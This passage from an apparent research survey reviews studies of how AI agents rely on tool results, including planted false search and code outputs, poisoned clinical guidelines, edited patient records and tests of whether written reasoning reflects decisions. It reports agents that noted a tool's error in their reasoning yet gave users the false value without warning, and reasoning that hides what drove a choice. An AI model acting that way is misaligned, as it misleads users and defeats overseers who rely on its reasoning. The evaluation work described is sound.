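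The adoption rate is the percentage of runs in which the agent's final answer contained the false content, counting only runs where that content reached the agent. The table gives the average across the models.

| False content | Adoption rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Search: an outdated or easily confused value | 68.0 |
| Search: an invented name or implausible number | 36.9 |
| Search: the answer to an unrelated question | 12.6 |
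| Sub-agent: a false claim in place of a main claim | 40.1 |
| Sub-agent: a false claim added to the true ones | 27.3 |
| Code: a result wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5 |
| Code: a result wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5 |

A high adoption rate does not always indicate poor judgement. If every search result names Scholz, an agent whose training ended some time ago has good reason to trust the results over its memory. Some models may also have named Scholz without searching, because the false value had often been correct in the past. Those answers would count towards the adoption rate even though they came from outdated memory rather than the search results.

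The override rate avoids this second problem by including only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without a tool. When the altered results contained the most plausible errors, the agents adopted the false content on 56.4% of these questions for search, 26.8% for the sub-agent and 33.5% for code. False search results overrode correct answers more than half the time even on facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving the altered results.

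Accepting false tool results is harder to excuse in arithmetic, because an agent can check the calculation itself. Models in the GPT family solved 85% to 94% of the problems without a tool, but adopted false results on about half or more of the problems they could solve. Muse Glimmer did so on only 4.7%. Agents were more likely to accept an error when it left the sign unchanged, which suggests that many noticed an impossible sign but didn't check the size of the number.

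Larger models were generally more resistant, though not with every tool. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the most plausible errors about half the time. Their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%.

Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which an agent questioned a tool's false output, and even stated the correct value, but still gave the user the false one. Agents often made more tool calls after false results, especially when running code, but they rarely warned the user about the conflict. An auditor who saw the extra calls and stated doubts in a trace could easily conclude that the agent had handled the error well. When agents were instructed to verify results, they adopted false results less often with all three tools, and their accuracy was largely preserved when the tools worked correctly.

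### Whether checking changes the answer

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied what happens after an agent receives a false tool result that it can check. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, asks questions about small tables of data. In one example, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. The table itself is unchanged, so the agent can find the error by reading the rows.

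Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. False results lowered the success rate from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents, and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen. These figures include runs in which the agent never called the tool that would have returned the false result. The agent received the false result in 86% of runs in LangGraph and AutoGen and 74% in smolagents. If the other runs succeeded at the normal rate, the success rate among affected runs fell by about 37 points in LangGraph (32/0.86), 53 in smolagents and 30 in AutoGen.

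In ToxicBench, a check is a new tool call that returns relevant evidence after the false result. Tao and Yin record separately whether the agent made a check and whether it then gave the right answer, so they can distinguish an agent that accepted the false result immediately from one that checked it and accepted it anyway.

An agent may do better after checking its answer simply because it tried again. In the main experiment, only the first eligible result was false, so an agent that made a second attempt could receive correct data without suspecting anything. Tao and Yin therefore compared agents told to verify their first answer with agents that just did the task again. Repeating the task also helped considerably, so a higher score after an instruction to verify is weak evidence that the instruction made the agent check more carefully.

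In further experiments, the tool could return false results repeatedly, and some agents still gave the wrong answer after checking. These agents may have relied on the check. If the second call repeated the error, the agent's answer followed from the evidence it received, and its mistake was to check a faulty tool by using it again. To show that an agent disregarded a check, an evaluator needs runs in which the check returned the correct value and the agent still reported the false one.

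The tables were also unusually easy to check, with only 4 to 12 rows in the numerical tasks. An agent working with a million-row database would have to write a different query to verify a total, and it might check less often.

### Delivering the same result in another form

Even when a tool result is correct and available, its effect can depend on how the agent receives it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that used PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions whose answers the researchers had confirmed by running the program.

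In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the model's input. In another, it saved the report as a file and gave the agent a table of contents for opening the sections it wanted. Many agents also had the simulator write selected values to a second file, which showed the same results with more digits.

When the report was a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 never opened it in 42% to 60% of their runs, and usually answered from the second file. This led to rounding errors. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, the correct option, while the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750. When the value a model saw could lead to this mistake, GPT-5.2 made it 26 times out of 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it once in 35.

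The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun every simulation and find where each agent went wrong. For questions with a numerical answer, they calculated how often an agent computed the correct value, how often it saw that value after computing it, and how often it gave the right answer after seeing it. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of runs in which the agent computed, saw and correctly reported the value. For GPT-5.2, this was:

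report in the input: 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953 ≈ 0.60

report as a file: 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 ≈ 0.47

Most of the loss came after the calculation. GPT-5.2 ran the right simulation almost as often in both conditions, but it was less likely to get the correct value and, when it did, much less likely to report it correctly.

To isolate the effect of delivery, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions, then continued each run both with the simulation report in the model's input and with the report as a file. Over three repeats, it answered 280 of 393 questions correctly with the report in its input and 243 with the file, a fall of 9.4 percentage points. The simulation and all earlier steps were identical, so this is unusually good evidence that the form of delivery changed the agent's decisions.

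The effect varied by model. In full runs, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 but changed by less than one point for GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models. Telling the agents to answer from the report almost eliminated the skipping. With that instruction, agents that had seen the right value answered correctly about 99% of the time. Telling them to round correctly made no clear difference.

If an agent took its answer entirely from the simulation and never opened the report, an evaluator who withheld only the report would find little effect. The agent relies on the tool but not on the document that the tool's designers expected it to use. This matters if the agent then cites the report as its source.

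Tools can also deliver only part of a result. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose search matched 4,772 documents. The tool returned 20 of them under a heading that gave 20 as the total found, so the agent could not know about the rest. The study compared incomplete descriptions like this one with versions that included the missing information. The fuller descriptions reduced unsupported claims about search coverage, result totals and estimated values by 62 to 92 percentage points. However, agents still used document numbers as scan numbers, even when the output identified the numbering system.

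An agent may also need to see all the matching records, not just a count of them, before it treats ambiguity as a reason to stop. In one set of tasks in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), two records matched an ambiguous request. A group of 18 agents acted in 24.0% of runs when the tool listed both records. They acted in 64.0% of runs when it showed only the first record and a count of the matches, even though they could tell from the count that another record existed and could have listed it with a separate tool.

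### Answers before and after each tool call

These experiments all change what the agent receives, but in *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) left the tool results unchanged and asked the agent to choose an answer immediately before and after each one. They used Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that reads images, with tools for tasks such as reading text, detecting objects and cropping. The agent made 15,782 tool calls across five benchmarks.

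The agent's choice changed from wrong to right after 11.8% of the calls, changed from right to wrong after 9.9%, and stayed the same after the remaining 78.3%. The similar numbers of helpful and harmful changes suggest that the agent was not good at judging which calls were worth making.

Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the tool. A rerun baseline, with two forced answers and no new result between them, would help test this. If 5% of choices still changed from wrong to right, chance variation could account for about two-fifths of the helpful changes, but if almost none did, the tools probably caused the helpful changes.

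An agent's confidence can also change when its choice does not, as Jain and Vedam's experiment with duplicate passages suggested. Suppose the agent in the dose example gives the lower dose a probability of 0.55 before it runs the calculator and 0.95 afterwards. It chooses the lower dose both times, but the calculator's result has removed most of its doubt. An evaluator would have to record the probability of each option to detect this change.

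Some tool results also become useful only later. Cropping an image may not change the agent's answer until another tool reads the text in the cropped area. The test would then attribute the whole change to the text-reading tool. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may miss calls whose benefit is delayed.

An April 2026 addition to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 describes one set of tests in which the model often discussed a hint in its reasoning and appeared to use it, but the grader did not judge the final answer to have changed. OpenAI suggests that evidence can influence the reasoning without changing the output, though it could not rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint.

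In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to an object being visible in an image. Every image contained the object, and the researchers added a written tool result saying that it was or was not there. When the result was correct, the average probability was 0.993. When the result falsely said the object was absent, the average fell to 0.142. Telling the model to distrust results that contradicted the image raised this only to 0.461.

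The same team built a controller that decides whether to allow each tool call. It reduced average calls per task from 2.73 to 1.02, and average accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is good evidence that the agent did not need many of its calls, but it is not evidence that the agent would have ignored their results, because the controller was trained to skip calls unlikely to correct a wrong answer.

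### Why agents both underuse and overtrust evidence

The same way of handling evidence can make an agent seem to ignore its tools in one experiment and trust them too much in another. Suppose an agent is choosing between two answers, is 80% confident in one of them, and treats every tool result as 95% reliable (again, the numbers are invented). If the result agrees with the agent, its confidence rises to:

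(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.99

If the result disagrees, its confidence in the original answer falls to:

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The agent keeps its answer in the first case and abandons it in the second. In ordinary use, most results may agree with what a capable model would have answered without them, so an evaluator would see few changed answers, while one who planted false results would see the same agent change many. Neither set of results alone would show how much the agent relies on its tools.

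A model's prior knowledge affects how far it follows a result. If the agent in the calculation started with 99% confidence, it would still be about 84% confident after a contradictory result and would keep its answer. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false search results least often for facts that never change and most often for facts that change quickly. LiveBrowseComp and BrowseComp can also give different impressions of the same agent, because it has to rely on search for recent events but can use search mainly to confirm an answer it already suspects.

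Plausibility also affects whether agents adopt a result, although they seem to judge it crudely. They adopted invented names and implausible numbers about three times as often as answers to unrelated questions (36.9% compared with 12.6%). An invented politician is at least the right kind of answer to a question about who is chancellor, unlike the number 11. Many agents may check for this without checking whether the answer is likely to be true.

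Presentation can change an agent's response even when the content stays the same. When Yang and colleagues gave models false calculations, the models adopted them much more often when they were presented as code tool output than as information from the user. Trusting the tool more could be reasonable, since computers make fewer arithmetic errors than people, but it leaves the agent poorly protected when the tool is wrong. Presentation may also explain some of the apparent neglect of evidence in long searches. In the substitution experiments, the altered search results stated a short answer to the agent's question, whereas a document in Fan and colleagues' study might support only one of several clues, and the agent had to connect the clues itself.

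This account does not explain the agents that stated the correct value and then reported the false one. Their reasoning suggests that the false value had not persuaded them, so their answers did not reliably reflect what they had concluded. They may have treated the task as a request to pass on the tool's output. An evaluator could test this by asking the agent separately what the tool returned and what it thinks the correct answer is. If the agent gives the false value for the first question and the correct value for the second, it has detected the error, and the remaining problem is getting it to tell the user.

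## Medical agents: causal tests set beside accuracy scores

Collaco and colleagues proposed measuring workflow fidelity alongside accuracy, which is useful only if a system can score well on one and poorly on the other. Medicine is a good field in which to check this because a few studies measure both in the same systems. They measure accuracy on unaltered cases, then alter a patient's record, a tool result or a source and measure how the answers change.

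### Changing one fact in a cancer patient's record

In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) tested six models on 224 cases prepared for tumour boards, the meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Each case has a patient record, typically about 80,000 characters long, and a list of treatments that expert oncologists endorsed or rejected.

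The conventional measure in the study, the Consensus Match Score (CMS), compares a model's recommendations with that list:

CMS = 0.6 × R(strong) + 0.2 × R(tacit) + 0.15 × (1 − V) + 0.05 × P

R(strong) is the share of clearly agreed treatments that the model recommends, and R(tacit) is the share of tacitly agreed treatments that it recommends. V is the rate at which it recommends rejected treatments, and P is a judge's rating of how plausible its other suggestions are. A model can do well on this measure by recommending the usual treatment for the patient's type of cancer, whatever the rest of the record contains.

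Turk's Causal Sensitivity Score (CSS) is meant to detect this. A program edits one fact in the record, and the model makes recommendations from both the original and the edited version. A language model judge then compares the two sets of recommendations with the change Turk specified in advance. It gives 1 if the recommendations changed as specified, 0.5 if the model acknowledged the new fact or made only some of the specified changes, and 0 if nothing relevant changed. The CSS is the average of these scores.

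| Fact changed | Comparisons per model | Range of CSS across models |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarker result reversed | 129 | 0.33–0.52 |
| Earlier treatment recorded as having failed | 269 | 0.58–0.87 |
| Biomarker result deleted | 80 | 0.23–0.41 |
| Surgery added to or removed from the history | 306 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Stage of the disease changed | 5 | 0.30–1.00 |

Turk pre-registered the 12 kinds of edit in these five families. Before testing any model, he fixed which records each edit applied to, what text it would change, how the recommendations should respond and how the judge should score them, so he could not choose the edits or rules that gave the most striking result. Turk notes that he wrote the rules himself and that no independent clinician has vetted them, so they may still be medically unsound.

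### Working through the HER2 edit

Some breast and stomach tumours produce too much of a protein called HER2. One of Turk's edits changes the wording to "HER2-negative" in records that describe the tumour as HER2-positive. The model should then stop recommending trastuzumab, pertuzumab, tucatinib and T-DXd, which all target HER2.

In an invented example, a model reads the original record and recommends trastuzumab, pertuzumab and a chemotherapy drug. After the edit, it scores 1 if it recommends only the chemotherapy drug, 0.5 if it drops pertuzumab but keeps trastuzumab, and 0 if it repeats the original list. Its CMS is the same in all three cases because CMS depends only on the recommendations for the original record.

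A model could also score 0 for a sensible reason. The program replaces "HER2-positive" and "HER2+", but it would miss a pathology report that gives the result as "3+", the top of the usual scale. The record may also still list trastuzumab among the patient's medicines. Such details are grounds for doubting the edited sentence. The expected change is itself debatable for T-DXd, because doctors also give it to some patients whose breast tumours have low HER2 levels, which traditionally count as HER2-negative.

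This problem is more serious in the surgery edits. One edit deletes the entry for an operation, such as a mastectomy, and the model is then expected to stop planning treatment as a follow-up to surgery. Turk acknowledges that other notes may still describe the patient as "post-op". The rule also requires the model's reasons to mention that the operation is no longer documented. But the model receives only the edited record, so it can tell that an entry is missing only if another note still refers to the operation.

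### How the two scores rank the models

The table gives both scores for each model. The last column, calculated from Turk's results for each family, leaves out the surgery edits.

| Model | CMS | CSS | CSS without surgery edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.48 |
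| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.66 |

The data are compatible with the two scores being unrelated, so Turk's description of the two rankings as nearly opposite is too strong. Their rank correlation is −0.49, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would still occur 36% of the time with only six models. Much of the correlation comes from Grok, which has the lowest CMS and the highest CSS. Without Grok, the correlation among the other five is −0.1. With all six models but no surgery edits, it is −0.03.

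The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is more convincing. They have the same CMS, but Sonnet responded correctly more often when an earlier treatment had failed (0.77 against 0.58) and when a biomarker result was reversed (0.42 against 0.33). GPT-5.4 did better when the biomarker result was missing (0.39 against 0.27), so the ranking still depends on which facts the evaluator changes.

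Turk does not report a rerun baseline. The models ran at their default settings, which involve some randomness, so a model might drop one of two drugs by chance and earn half a point. Chance changes probably matter less here than in a test that counts any change, because the CSS counts only changes in a specified direction.

### What the medical raters found

To keep models from judging themselves, Turk used GPT-5.4 to judge the other five models and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge GPT-5.4. Opus was the stricter judge. When it judged all six models, the five that GPT-5.4 had judged scored 4 to 7 points lower than before, but the ranking stayed the same, so the stricter judge does not explain why GPT-5.4 came last.

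Three medical professionals then scored 100 of the comparisons without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge agreed with their majority on 69. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 overall. It was 0.67 for reversed biomarkers but only 0.16 for surgery and 0.07 for deleted biomarkers.

The average scores were much closer. For surgery, the judge's average was 0.10 and the raters' was 0.09. The CSS is therefore better for comparing models over many cases than for deciding whether a model handled a particular patient correctly, as Turk also advises.

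The raters also flagged 37 of the 100 comparisons as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 that involved surgery. In some, the program had added curative surgery to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly kept its recommendations unchanged in such a case would score 0.

Turk calls the low surgery scores a "universal safety blind spot" and argues that they persist when the incoherent cases are removed. But removing those cases leaves only 20 comparisons, between one and five per model, and the raters gave Grok an average of 0.4 on its five comparisons. The models may well respond poorly to surgical history, but these edits cannot show how poorly.

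Asking a language model to write the edits might not solve the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models tried to change a question's correct answer to a specified alternative by making a small, medically plausible edit. Only 228 of their 900 attempts were valid. Most of the failed edits were plausible but did not change the answer as required.

### The same edits with an agent

Turk repeated the surgery test with agents that had to fetch the record one section at a time, on up to 100 comparisons per model. The CSS rose from 0.07 to 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.07 to 0.24 for GPT-5, and rose less for three other models. The CSS stayed at 0.05 for GPT-5.4, although that model opened the section on procedures about as often as the others, so an audit of its tool calls would not have distinguished it from them.

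Turk suggests that GPT-5.4's problem is responding to information rather than finding it. That is possible, but besides changing access to the record, the agent test cut each section off at 8 kilobytes, so an agent may have seen fewer of the notes that contradicted the edit. As a better control, Turk proposes giving each model the retrieved text directly, without the agent loop.

GPT-5 earned 22 more half points and 6 more full points as an agent, so 11 of its 17 points of improvement came from partial credit. For the deleted operations, partial credit means the model acknowledged the change but kept its recommendations.

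### Masking part of a chest X-ray

In imaging, an evaluator can cover the part of a picture that a system gives as its evidence. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, did this with an agent that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. The agent can call a tool that returns a score for the finding and sometimes marks a region of the image. It then updates its estimate:

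new probability = (1 − α) × current probability + α × tool's score

Here α is a fixed weight. The formula guarantees that the tool's score affects the estimate, so only the effect of the marked region remains to be tested.

When the researchers masked the region that the tool had predicted, the tool's score did not fall. They explain that the tool compensated by switching to the next most relevant region, which gave nearly the same score. They then took the 77 cases in which the agent had adopted evidence and masked the region it had used. The agent's predictions got worse, with the Brier score rising from 0.441 to 0.470.

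The Brier score measures how far predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes. For each case it is (p − g)², where p is the predicted probability that a finding is present, and g is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. An agent that gives a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the finding is present and 0.64 if it is absent. The evaluator averages the scores over all cases, and lower is better.

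Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the agent's predictions on these 77 cases were worse than uninformative guesses even before the masking. The increase of 0.029 is also small. If the finding were present in every case and the agent always gave the same probability, the masking would have lowered that probability from about 0.34 to 0.31.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the adopted region is causally integral to the agent's decision. The contrast between the two tests shows that a zero result for a tool can be misleading, because the tool may have found a substitute. But the second test is weak evidence that the agent relied on the region it adopted, because the researchers did not also mask a random region of the same size as a control. This control matters because, in their tool test, masking random regions lowered the tool's score by 0.084, compared with 0.133 for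 regions that human annotators had marked.

The paper's explanation of the first test also makes the second harder to interpret. If the tool finds another region and returns the same score, the evidence entering the formula has not changed, so the worse predictions would have to come from somewhere else, such as the model's own view of the damaged image. The paper describes no step that prevents the tool from moving to another region. It also says that the best agent, which was used in this test, took its scores from a "non-visual" source, so it is unclear what the masked region contributed.

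The zero may not reflect compensation either. In its main mode, the tool returns a score for the whole image without marking any region, so in some cases there may have been nothing to mask. To settle these questions, the researchers could stop the tool from relocating and compare the adopted region with a random one. They could also record how far each probability moved, because changes that help in some cases and hurt in others can cancel out in the average Brier score.

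### Choosing between a real guideline and an altered one

An agent can rely fully on a guideline and still do harm if it picked the wrong one. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 500 invented hospital cases. Each case included an authentic guideline excerpt and a version with a harmful or suspicious alteration, and the models had to choose the more trustworthy one. Across 10,500 decisions, they chose the authentic excerpt 59.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

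The models were worst at noticing changes to clinical content. They chose the altered version in 61.7% of cases when it lacked a drug warning, 54.9% when it lacked allergy information and 54.2% when it contained a dosing error, but only 11.9% when it was marked as outdated. These rates call for some caution because some cases seem to have been counted under several types of alteration. The counts for the ten types add up to 12,002, which is more than the total number of decisions.

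The order of the excerpts mattered more than the choice of model. Models picked the first excerpt 72.7% of the time. Their accuracy was 82.3% when the authentic guideline came first and 36.7% when the altered one did. Omar and colleagues randomised the order, so this is good causal evidence that it shaped the decisions, even though it has no medical relevance.

A simple calculation suggests how little the content mattered. If a model either recognises the authentic guideline or guesses with a fixed preference for the first excerpt, it would have to recognise the guideline in about 19% of cases (0.823 + 0.367 − 1 = 0.19) and guess in the other 81% to match the two accuracy figures. The overall accuracy of 59.4% doesn't reveal this, because the order is randomised and the preference therefore helps about as often as it hurts.

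In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the models described the two excerpts as equivalent. This may explain the size of the order effect, since the models had to choose one even if they saw no difference. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that position had much less influence when it tried to bias three stronger models towards a particular answer position on medical questions. When the favoured position held a wrong answer, none of the three became less accurate. Order may matter most when a model cannot tell the options apart by their content.

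The models in the guideline study made a single choice and did not search, use tools or recommend a treatment. The study therefore tests how a model selects evidence, not whether that evidence then shapes its decision. Some of the alterations may also have been irrelevant to the patient, in which case the wrong choice would not have changed the treatment.

### Giving many models the same evidence

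In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, first without and then with an evidence report. An agent system wrote one report per question from a curated radiology source, and all models received the same reports. This amounts to a withholding experiment in which the whole report is either present or absent.

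The models agreed more when they had the report. The median share of models choosing the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%, and the average share answering correctly rose from 74% to 81%. Weaker models gained most. Ministral-8B improved from 54% to 76% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 85% to 88%.

On 11 questions, the models' agreement on a wrong answer increased. If the reports caused this, they influenced the models' decisions here too, even though an accuracy score counts the result only as a failure. The study cannot confirm that the reports were the cause, because it did not compare them with irrelevant or altered ones. DeepSeek R1-70B answered 142 questions correctly with the reports and 142 without them, but the reports may still have changed individual answers, with gains and losses cancelling out.

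### What similar accuracy can hide

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares the most closely matched pair of systems. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the same medical search agent, one rewarded for correct answers and the other rewarded for them only when its cited evidence supported its claims. The two versions answered 74.56% and 75.12% of questions correctly, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have considered them interchangeable. But 31.8% of the first version's claims were either uncited or unsupported by the evidence cited, compared with 4.7% of the second's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first version learned to answer from memory and add its justifications afterwards. That is plausible, but these rates only measure whether cited evidence supports the claims, so they cannot show how far either version relied on what it retrieved.

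Faulty tools can also reveal differences between systems that look equally capable. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine model configurations on clinical tasks that each could complete with working tools. When given faulty tool responses, the configurations failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of runs. Failures included missed or forbidden changes to patient records as well as wrong answers, so these rates measure how well an agent copes with faults more than how much it relies on the faulty responses.

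Strong dependence on evidence is not always desirable. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Without the reports, the nine models tested often answered that the effect of these replacements was uncertain. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment, even when the replacement was heroin.

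Part of this is instruction-following, since the questions asked what the studies showed. But even when the models were prompted to be sceptical, swapping in an implausible treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. These models followed a trial report closely, while the models in Turk's study often failed to respond to a changed line in a long record. A single score for reliance on medical evidence would hide that difference.

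Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model ignores irrelevant details. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of judgments about how urgently patients need care, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the original cases (91.7%, against 90.5% for clinicians). Its accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points when the researchers rewrote the cases in a more colourful tone. The model with the lowest original accuracy lost at most 3.62 points under any kind of rewriting.

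### Whether causal scores predict what happens to patients

None of these studies links a causal score to patients' health. Turk's CMS depends on the oncologists' consensus and his CSS on rules he wrote himself, while the other studies use exam answers, guideline texts or simulated tasks.

Some studies compare predictions with real outcomes. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on 1,000 hourly snapshots from intensive care, using hospital records to check whether each patient's organ function worsened over the next 12 hours. This still measures accuracy, but against a better reference than expert opinion.

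An evaluator cannot simply combine the two methods, because nobody knows the outcome for an altered record. If the evaluator lowers a patient's recorded blood pressure, for example, there is no way to know what would have happened to a patient with that reading. The evaluator would have to test the same agents on altered records to get causal scores and on unaltered records to compare their decisions with outcomes. The evaluator could then check whether agents with higher causal scores make fewer harmful errors than equally accurate agents with lower scores, though this would take far more than six models.

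Corrected laboratory results might allow a more direct test. When a laboratory withdraws a result and issues a new one, the record contains both versions and shows what happened to the patient afterward. An evaluator could give the agent each version in turn and check whether its recommendation changes appropriately, without inventing a patient.

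## Explanations and interpretability methods as evidence of use

Testing an agent by changing its evidence can require many reruns. It would be easier to ask the agent what it used, read its reasoning, or inspect the model's internal activity during the original run. Researchers have compared some of these shortcuts with the results of real edits, and the comparisons suggest that the shortcuts are more useful for choosing what to change than for showing what the agent relied on.

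### The agent's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out whatever decided the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found such cases in *Would this change your answer?* using CHIVE, a system from Anthropic and its fellows programme that looks for surprising behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs and, in its reasoning, explained the choice by the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list. When CHIVE moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

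Asking a model directly does not reliably show whether an input affected its decision. Karvonen and colleagues gave models posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute, and added the user's own opinion to each post. They then asked each model whether its verdict would change without that opinion. The verdict would have changed in 150 cases and stayed about the same in another 150. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time and Qwen3.5-397B answered "no" every time, so neither model's answers distinguished the two groups of cases.

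Training can improve these reports. After training on the results of thousands of CHIVE's edits, Qwen3-8B identified 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. The larger model identified only 11% but had no false positives.

The trained models did not seem to be introspecting. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, and Llama predicted that behaviour as well as Qwen did. When both were trained on data about Llama instead, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. They note that an earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test, so the question remains open. On the present evidence, an agent's statement that it used the guideline deserves about as much weight as the same statement from an outsider who knows the agent's habits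 and has read the record of the run.

### Editing a step of the reasoning

An evaluator can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. The evaluator stops the run after a chosen step, rewrites that step, lets the model continue from there, and compares the new answer with the original. In the dose example, the evaluator might change "28 is below the threshold" to "28 is above the threshold" and see whether the agent still recommends the lower dose.

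Project Ariadne, which applies Pearl's do-operation to reasoning, gives this test a formal structure. Khanzadeh treats each step as a function of the question, the earlier steps and the model's parameters, plus random noise. The final answer is a function of the question and all the steps. The causal sensitivity score for an edit is:

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

Here a is the original answer, a* is the answer after the edit, and S is their similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1. If the edit is substantial but S stays above a set threshold, Khanzadeh calls the result "causal decoupling".

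The framework allows four kinds of edit, including reversing a fact and denying a premise, but the experiment only reversed the logic of the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the answers were. The average similarity score was 0.03 for science questions, 0.06 for general knowledge and 0.33 for mathematics. Khanzadeh reports decoupling in 77% of 30 traces, but the rates for science (96%) and general knowledge (92%) cannot both come from those traces, because they would require at least 23 and 12 traces respectively, or 35 in total.

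A larger problem is that the score includes the agent's later corrections, so it measures the total effect of the first step. For general knowledge questions, longer reasoning went with more similar answers, which Khanzadeh suggests is because the agent had more chances to correct itself. But if the agent wrote out its corrections, they may well have determined the answer. The reasoning would then be useful, contrary to the "reasoning theater" that Khanzadeh infers. To separate these possibilities, an evaluator could require an answer immediately after the edited step, or edit the later steps as well.

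The similarity score also suits essays better than decisions. "Give 50 mg a day because of the patient's kidney function" and the same sentence with 100 mg differ only in the dose, so a judge might rate them as very similar even though one is an overdose. A language model is more likely to notice the difference than a method that counts shared words, but comparing the doses would be safer. Khanzadeh also reports no rerun baseline, although the framework's equations include noise, so some of the 0.33 for mathematics may be the difference between two attempts at the same problem.

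### From the evidence to the step, and from the step to the decision

Even a perfect experiment on an agent's reasoning might not test whether the evidence affects its decision. In a made-up example, an agent writes "kidney function is poor" before it recommends a dose. It recommends the lower dose in 18 of 20 runs with that sentence, but in only 2 of 20 when the evaluator changes "poor" to "normal". The difference in rates is 0.8, so the reasoning clearly affects the recommendation.

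But the agent may have taken the sentence from the patient's notes. If it writes "poor" in 19 of 20 runs when the calculator returns 28, and in 18 of 20 when the calculator returns 85, the calculator barely affects the sentence. Assuming the result can influence the dose only through that sentence, its effect on the dose is:

(19/20 − 18/20) × 0.8 = 0.04

The 28 may have almost no effect on the dose, even if the reasoning mentions it in every run and the dose depends heavily on the reasoning.

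*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, holds the evidence fixed and varies the agent's reasoning. It compares answers given after normal reasoning, after edited reasoning, and without reasoning, and measures the probability that the evidence supports the final answer. This is a good way to find out whether written reasoning keeps an agent's answers supported by the evidence, which matters to developers who train models on such reasoning or monitor it for safety. Because the evidence never changes, the method cannot detect an agent that answers from memory and happens to agree with the evidence.

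*Interventional Grounding Audits* tests the link from evidence to reasoning. The method replaces a term in one premise of a problem with a made-up symbol, runs the model again, and checks which steps reach a different conclusion. The study applied it to GPT-4o on 50 artificial logic problems with known proofs, so it could compare the steps that changed with the steps that should have changed. Few real tasks come with such a proof, so in the dose example a clinician would have to decide which steps should depend on the calculator.

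Evidence can also affect a decision without passing through the written reasoning. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) uses patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values during a run with values from another run, to estimate how much of the influence passes through the reasoning. In pilot tests, the estimate was close to 0 for many question-answering items and as high as 0.56 for some logic problems. This resembles Khanzadeh's contrast between factual questions and mathematics, and makes it more credible because the method is different. An agent may still have used its evidence when the estimate is near 0. The model could read the 28, settle on the lower dose, and write reasoning that plays no part in the choice.

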